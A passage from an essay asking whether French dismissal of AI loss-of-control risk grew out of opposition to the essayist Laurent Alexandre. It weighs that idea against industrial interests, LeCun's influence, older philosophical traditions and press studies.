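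Their main argument does not depend on models making mistakes. They hold that general AI requires some degree of autonomy, which they define as the ability to set one's own goals and actions and to order them. A system needs autonomy, they argue, to identify new problems as well as solve known ones. Generations of mathematicians had already judged which questions would be fruitful, so the model that worked through OpenAI's 4,000 mathematical problems did not have to decide whether they were worth solving.

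This distinction is better than Julia's because it allows for everything that machines achieved in 2026. It is not perfectly sharp, since a model that proves a hard theorem has to set itself smaller problems along the way and choose which to try first. It also offers little reassurance about control. If general intelligence requires a machine to set its own goals, then a company that wants to build general AI has to give its machine the ability whose absence reassured Ganascia. Pérez told the Opecst hearing that models are already becoming more autonomous as they learn to use tools.

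Andler and Khamassi's claim is also harder to test than a prediction about cars. Although a proof checker can verify an answer within minutes, mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a question was good.

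## Was French dismissal of AI risk built in opposition to Alexandre?

The merits of Ganascia's, Julia's and LeCun's arguments do not depend on Alexandre, but he may help explain why they found such a ready audience in France. For years he was the best-known French voice predicting superhuman AI, and he was also a polemicist who recommended embryo selection and compared countries by IQ. Scientists and commentators who disliked all this may have come to associate the whole subject with him, and dismissed the warning because it came from him.

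If French dismissal of AI risk was built in opposition to Alexandre, then French scientists, journalists and officials would have taken the risk of losing control of AI more seriously had he stayed in urology. That would be true only if they had him in mind when they dismissed the risk and had no other reasons strong enough to make them dismiss it anyway. It is much more plausible that he gave a convenient target to people who already doubted the risk.

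### Objections to Alexandre himself

Alexandre came to AI as an essayist and investor, not as a researcher. Lejeune complained that in the book with Besnier, Alexandre argued from probability in the tone of an argument from authority. Alexandre often relies on the authority of people who do build AI, such as Altman. He and Besnier also defended polemic openly, introducing their book as the kind of quarrel the ancient Greeks practised for the good of their democracy. That is a reasonable way to run a debate, but people in a quarrel choose the evidence that helps their side, so neither side's forecast is a neutral estimate.

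There is some evidence that Alexandre had a commercial interest in his claims about genetics. He bought a DNA-sequencing company the year before he published a book on the coming revolution in genomics, so he stood to gain if readers expected great things of the field. It is harder to see what he gains from warning that AI may escape control, beyond selling books and lectures. He has also attacked the big technology companies, which suggests he is not trying to promote them. Axel Kahn's complaint about his constant praise of transhumanism does not depend on his business interests.

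Testart objected to eugenics, which he called "another word for transhumanism", according to Gènéthique. Alexandre did not deny the connection, and answered that IVF could serve either medicine or enhancement. The two men therefore largely agreed on what Alexandre was proposing but disagreed about whether it was shameful.

Alexandre also has ties to the political right. He wrote a 2019 book on AI and democracy with Jean-François Copé, a former leader of France's main conservative party, and in 2023 he spoke at the conference of the European party to which the Rassemblement National then belonged. Olivier Rey spoke at the same conference and contradicted him, so an invitation there is weak evidence of what a speaker believes. The most serious political charge against Alexandre concerns race, and he answered it with the column against comparing groups' average intelligence.

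The anonymous website Mind Map IA, among others, accuses Alexandre of selling fear, and describes him as often "deliberately alarmist". It accepts that some of his claims rest on solid observations, such as how well language models write code, but treats others as provocations meant to shake people out of complacency. At the National Assembly in April 2026, Alexandre argued that the reassuring speakers were the ones doing harm.

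### What a distrusted witness can show

These objections affect how much Alexandre's word is worth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger, and then hears someone warn of it. The effect of the warning should depend on how likely that person was to give it in any case:

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | The reader's belief afterwards |
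|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

The last row describes a pure polemicist, who warns whether or not there is a danger. The reader learns nothing from him and stays at 10%. Her estimate would fall below 10% only if he were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. Proving that Alexandre is unqualified, self-interested and fond of frightening people would therefore remove a reason to worry about AI without giving a reason to be reassured.

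Readers can also consult better sources on AI risk than Alexandre. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in October 2023, the median answer was a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question's wording, that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Probably few of those researchers formed their opinion by reading Alexandre. Distrust of him would matter most to people who had no other reason to take the risk seriously, which may have been true of some French readers before ChatGPT.

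Alexandre's ethical views could also lead people to reject his forecast. Someone appalled by embryo selection may deny that machines will surpass us because they object to eugenics, rather than because of evidence about computers.

### Signs that he shaped the debate

Some texts do treat Alexandre as the main French figure on the subject. CNRS Le Journal's article on transhumanism presented him as an apostle of the movement. The Middle East Transparent essay *Le paranthrope algorithmique post-humain* describes AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and the fear that learning machines will overtake *Homo sapiens*, then names Nick Bostrom and Alexandre together.

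Mind Map IA reduces the French debate to two positions. In its account, Julia and Villani see AI as powerful software that people can control, while Alexandre thinks AI is crossing thresholds that make this description dangerously misleading. A reader who accepted this division would assume that anyone who doubted Julia agreed with Alexandre.

His opponents also met him directly. Besnier wrote a book with him, Testart debated him in *La Vie*, and Rey answered him at the 2023 conference. These encounters could easily entrench the idea that worrying about superior machines went together with embryo selection and brain implants.

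Others treated him as an expert. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the AI governance think tank The Future Society, interviewed him on the geopolitics of AI and robotics for Institut Veolia's *Field Actions* (2018). *L'expertise partout accessible à tous* (Soudoplatoff, 2018), a paper for the liberal think tank Fondapol, cited his advice on resisting mass unemployment among white-collar workers. Alexandre was therefore prominent enough to provoke a reaction, but not every French institution considered a subject discredited by association with him.

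The most suggestive evidence is how readily French authors equate AI risk with transhumanism. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (February 2025), the philosopher Alombert called transhumanism the main ideology of Silicon Valley and said it served the digital giants. She attributed the idea of an imminent superintelligence to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who worked for Google. She found the same "mythology" in the March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

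Describing both that letter and Kurzweil's views as transhumanism hides their most important disagreement. Both start from the premise that machines may surpass people, but Kurzweil looks forward to superintelligence and wants to merge with it, while the letter called for a delay and did not mention enhancement. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both worry about control.

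Still, the connection between transhumanism and warnings about AI is real. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to popularise the danger of superhuman AI. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and owns a brain-implant company. A French philosopher could learn all of this without reading Alexandre.

### Whom the sceptics were answering

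Alombert does not name Alexandre. Neither does the journalist and essayist Kyrou (2018) in *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle*, although his essay appeared about a year after *La guerre des intelligences* and attacks very similar reasoning. Kyrou discusses Musk's argument that machines will surpass us within about thirty years, that we will then be like their pets, and that we should therefore join our brains to them. He calls this solution simplistic and complains that it reduces intelligence to its most competitive form, something like IQ. Almost all of this would apply to Alexandre, but Kyrou's examples are Musk, Kurzweil, Mark Zuckerberg and the founders of Google.

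Kyrou also mentions a special report on five ways of seeing machine thought, which *Le Monde* published around New Year 2018, when Alexandre's book was still new. Kyrou gives three of the five, represented by Zuckerberg (the techno-optimists), Musk (the militant alarmists) and Kurzweil (the apostles of superintelligence). Alexandre was a famous French example for at least one of these roles, but *Le Monde* chose an American.

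The dates also count against the idea that French scepticism began as a reply to Alexandre's best-known book, *La guerre des intelligences*, which came out in October 2017. According to Kyrou's references, Ganascia published *Le mythe de la Singularité* in February of that year. He added it to his university's online archive on 27 April. Its blurb names Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates among the people who envisage a singularity and worry about it.

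Parliament had also started early, in February 2016, when the Senate's economic affairs committee asked parliament's science office for a report on AI. *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017) was the result, and the office adopted it unanimously on 14 March 2017. The last word of the title means "demystified", so the aim of calming people about AI had official backing seven months before Alexandre's book.

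These dates rule out the book as the cause, but they don't rule out Alexandre himself. He had been a public figure since at least 2011, and his debate with Besnier had appeared in 2016, so Ganascia and the two rapporteurs could well have had him in mind.

People were linking the singularity to transhumanism before then, drawing on American sources. In a blog post on the industrial strategies behind the singularity, the technology consultant Ezratty (2015) wrote that transhumanism completed the singularity movement, and linked to an essay on the American site Wait But Why. INC's *L'intelligence artificielle*, a white paper from the national consumer institute, attributed enthusiasm for the singularity to approaches from "across the Atlantic", and gave Kurzweil's transhumanism and Musk's cyborgs as examples.

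Some of the hostility is older still. Alombert draws on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, whose 1958 book, published two years before Alexandre was born, criticised the "mythical representation of the robot", in which people imagine a machine as a human double with a soul of its own. She also quotes a 1980 lecture by Georges Canguilhem, who supervised Simondon's thesis. Canguilhem thought that advertisers had taken over scientific metaphors such as "artificial brain", and that talk of thinking machines hid the people who made the decisions. Philosophy students who had absorbed this tradition were ready to distrust the idea of superintelligence before anyone in France was promoting it.

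Andler and Khamassi's doubts come from cognitive science. They describe the history of AI as a series of retreats, in which researchers first set aside consciousness, understanding, emotion and the sense of being the author of one's actions. This meant giving up on a synthetic copy of human intelligence, which would have needed all of these. Someone who sees AI this way will be slow to believe that a few years of progress have restored the original ambition, whatever Alexandre says.

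LeCun's targets are mostly in California. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, he called people who expect superintelligence from larger language models "LLM pilled" and hypnotised. He blamed a monoculture in which laboratories hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Musk declared that humanity had entered the singularity. LeCun replied to Musk and to Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, according to *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*.

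Researchers outside France also hold these opinions. At the Paris conference of February 2025, the American statistician Michael Jordan said that he "particularly hates the term AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to HEC Paris. Ten years earlier, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Prominent researchers in America dismissed the risk in much the same terms without a figure like Alexandre to provoke them, so their French colleagues would probably have dismissed it without him too.

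These authors' failure to name Alexandre is ambiguous evidence, because academics sometimes refuse to name a polemicist they despise. But they also leave out the distinctive parts of his argument. They discuss Google, Neuralink, science fiction and the history of computing, and say little or nothing about French schools, IQ tables or the yellow vests. When French critics do name Alexandre, as Testart, Besnier and the geneticists in *Le Monde* did, they mostly argue about genes and enhancement.

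### Ten years of newspapers and posts

In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis studied who shaped French discussion of AI between 2012 and 2022, using 13,795 articles from nine national newspapers, about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook. Tsimpoukis used a program to identify topics by grouping passages that shared unusually many words, then mapped which people and organisations often appeared together in the press and which X users often retweeted one another.

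In newspapers from 2016 to 2019, four groups of names dominated:

- Technology companies and their owners, among them Google, Apple, Musk and Zuckerberg.
- The French government and the European Union, including Macron and Villani.
- Carmakers such as Toyota and BMW.
- Defence, aerospace and security companies such as Thales and Airbus.

The left-wing newspaper *L'Humanité*, the CGT trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee formed a small group that did not fit. Tsimpoukis does not mention Alexandre in any of these groups.

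Risk-related topics became prominent in the press in 2015, with the open letter on autonomous weapons. Hawking and Musk signed it, so many French newspaper readers would have encountered the idea of dangerous AI through famous foreigners. Government announcements increased coverage again in 2018, when Macron presented a national strategy and Villani published his report.

People exchanging technology and business news formed the largest community on X in 2016–2019, with 37% of users. Alexandre would have fit best among the think-tank members, intellectuals and conference speakers, who made up 7.5%.

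Alexandre appears once in the published results, in a post from a community of far-right users and people spreading misinformation. This community made up 4.4% of X users in 2020–2022. The post's author believed that the "Great Reset", a supposed plot by the world's elites, would make humanity submit to AI. He or she called this the dream of Alexandre, the essayist Jacques Attali, Bill Gates and George Soros, and cited Hawking to warn about their project.

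The post expresses both hatred of Alexandre and terror of AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hostility to Alexandre led people to dismiss AI risk, though we cannot tell from one post how common the combination was.

The study also suggests another way the subject could have become disreputable. From 2016 onwards, about 5% of the Facebook material concerned apocalyptic scenarios, in which AI appeared alongside zombies and extraterrestrials. Groups interested in mysticism and literature posted an unusual amount of this material. By 2020–2022, conspiracy theories accounted for 9% of the Facebook material. A scientist who mainly saw AI doom discussed alongside such topics would have had reason to avoid it, even without having heard of Alexandre.

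However, his absence from the press results is only moderate evidence. The map of names included only those that appeared together in more than 30 articles, so it could omit someone whom journalists mentioned fairly often but alongside varying names. Two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, supplied half of the articles, which favours companies. Tsimpoukis left out weeklies, including *L'Express*, where Alexandre had a column, as well as television, radio and the online lectures that made him famous. The articles also stop in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released.

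The results are strong enough to reject the idea that the daily press treated AI as Alexandre's subject, but they cannot exclude the possibility that he strongly affected a few dozen influential people. If Ganascia, Villani and a handful of editors had all been appalled by the same lecture, a count of names in newspapers would hardly have changed.

The left-wing press had its own reasons for focusing on other issues. After Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival in 2019, newspapers on the left and centre-left wrote more about surveillance, civil liberties and regulation, while those on the right concentrated on business and innovation. A journalist worried about police cameras may find superintelligence a distraction, and Alombert's position is close to this. She accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks people have posed the problem badly. She fears that people will stop expressing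 themselves, that culture will become uniform and that companies will manipulate opinion. *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026) continues that discussion of AI's psychological and social effects. Alombert used to sit on the Conseil national du numérique, a body that advised the government on digital policy, so people in official circles heard this view too.

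### National champions

French officials had an obvious motive for playing down the risk, because they wanted a French AI industry. In the English summary of its 2017 report, *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, the parliamentary office OPECST already asked whether France and Europe were well placed in a "world race that has started".

In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, appointed a commission to advise the government on generative AI. Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, and the economist Philippe Aghion chaired it. Its members included LeCun, then at Meta; Luc Julia of Renault; and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. The start-up, founded that spring, was already France's main hope of competing with OpenAI. Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, was also a member, but Alexandre was not.

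The Commission de l'intelligence artificielle published 25 recommendations in March 2024, mostly about training, research, computing power and investment. The opening chapter of its report does include the question of whether we should prepare for an AI "smarter than us", but it is listed twelfth, after questions about working conditions, art, the quality of information, the planet and a possible investment bubble.

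AI safety campaigners complained that the commission treated the abilities of current systems as nearly fixed, and PauseAI France, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, began writing a reply. The commission's membership lends their complaint some support. A government that appoints LeCun and Julia will probably hear that superhuman AI is not an urgent problem, and a company head has an interest in avoiding rules that would slow his company down. Any of the members could have concluded that the problem was not urgent without holding a grudge against Alexandre.

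Mensch gave his own reasons. In April 2024 he told *The New York Times* that the rhetoric of artificial general intelligence was about "creating God", and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. This resembles Ganascia's complaint about a new millenarianism, but Mensch was talking about American companies. He also told French senators that spring that the people who write this kind of software always control its output. That is wrong for language models, whose makers regularly find behaviour they did not intend or predict.

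His opinions match his interests, so outsiders cannot tell which came first. He may have founded a company because he thought AI was controllable, or he may have become more convinced of this after founding it.

The French government's behaviour fits the industrial explanation well. In November 2023, while the European Union was finishing its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models on which other products depend, and proposed codes of conduct instead. In December Macron warned against regulating things that Europe would then no longer produce or invent. Germany also had a start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha, and both Germany and Italy took this position without having a public figure like Alexandre to react against.

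France also took over the series of international summits that Britain had started at Bletchley Park with the AI Safety Summit. The Paris summit in February 2025, with Bouverot as its main organiser, was called the AI Action Summit, and safety was only one of several themes.

But wanting an AI industry doesn't fully explain France's dismissal of AI risk, because Britain wanted one too. The British government was proud of Google DeepMind and hoped to attract other AI companies, yet it made catastrophic risk central to its summit at Bletchley and founded a public institute to test advanced models. France signed the summit's declaration, which mentioned catastrophic harm, but showed much less enthusiasm for the subject afterwards.

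### The missing alarm

Britain also had prominent people who said publicly that AI frightened them. Bostrom directed an institute at Oxford, Russell is British, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. France had nobody comparable. In mid-2024, the whole French AI safety community had perhaps twenty people, and the French Center for AI Safety, which tries to interest the public and officials in the subject, was just starting.

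The 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, went jointly to Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun for their work on neural networks. By 2023 Bengio and Hinton were both warning that AI might cause human extinction. LeCun answered that AI researchers mostly reacted to such prophecies with a facepalm. Of the three, France listened most to LeCun, the French laureate and the only sceptic. His opinion alone had a large effect there, and that effect has no connection with Alexandre.

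The press could also turn to a sceptic, Ganascia. The radical anti-technology collective Pièces et main d'œuvre mocked him as the supposed "reference author" of *Le Monde* and the voice of science and moderation. Though hostile, the description suggests why an editor might call him. He had the credentials and could explain in a few sentences why readers should not panic.

Under this explanation, hardly anyone had presented the arguments about AI risk to French officials, who were never especially resistant to them. This explains the difference from Britain, but not why so few French scientists spoke up. Alexandre might be part of the reason. A researcher who privately worried about losing control of AI could have kept quiet for fear of sounding like him. Journalists who wanted an alarming guest could also call Alexandre, so they had less reason to look for a worried computer scientist.

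Neither idea is absurd, but anyone who wanted an eminent alternative to Alexandre could have quoted Bengio at any time. He was born in Paris, speaks French and gives interviews to French media. Parliament's science office did consult him for its 2024 report (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), which compared France's strategy with those of almost twenty other countries and linked people's reactions to AI to its place in science fiction. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the office acknowledged at a later hearing that some developments were arriving faster than it had imagined.

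### Evidence that could decide between the explanations

A historian could start with the 2024 commission's private emails and early drafts. If members mentioned Alexandre when they discussed superhuman AI, the claim would be much stronger. If they talked about Mistral's competitors and the AI Act, the industrial explanation would be more likely. Interviews could show whether any French researchers kept quiet to avoid resembling him, although people are poor judges of why they didn't do something ten years ago.

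Someone could also repeat Tsimpoukis's work on a better sample that covers every French article, broadcast and book rejecting the idea of superhuman AI, including those in weeklies and on television. They would count whom each one names, and separate texts about enhancement from texts about losing control of AI. A rise in mentions of Alexandre after 2017, together with more hostile treatment of AI risk in the same texts, would support the claim.

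Readers in Quebec can also buy Alexandre's books, but Quebec has Yoshua Bengio and no equivalent of Mistral. If scientists and officials there worry more about AI than their French colleagues do, respected local voices and industrial interests probably shape opinion more than Alexandre does. Any difference would be partial, since Serge Larivée, who dismisses the singularity, teaches at the same Montreal university as Bengio.

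An experiment could measure whether Alexandre's name puts people off the argument today. Researchers would give French readers the same short argument about losing control of AI, attributed at random to Alexandre, to Bengio or to nobody. They would need about 1,600 readers per version to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points between any two. Even a large effect would not show what Ganascia was thinking in 2017.

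The autumn of 2026 was a rough natural test of whether Alexandre's presence was enough to discredit the subject among French editors. He was still contributing to the debate, and Atlantico listed him first among the contributors to its September round table, but other French publications still covered AI risk. On 8 September, Puel (2026), in *Une intelligence surnaturelle est arrivée sur terre*, introduced readers of Le Grand Continent, a serious review of international politics, to a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist. In October, Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) examined five scenarios, including a superintelligence indifferent to human survival, biological weapons and nuclear war. It suggested that the most credible danger might be AI's effects on society, through unemployment, disinformation and division.

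The dismissals of that autumn were aimed at technology companies rather than at Alexandre. NVO's *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), an article in a magazine linked to the CGT union, described the danger to human existence as a belief that research had tirelessly refuted and that helped technology giants influence regulation. Its headline accused "tech bosses" of wanting to frighten people. Research has not refuted the risk, and many of the researchers in Grace's survey took it seriously. But a trade union has its own long-standing reasons to distrust employers who announce that a machine is about to change everything.
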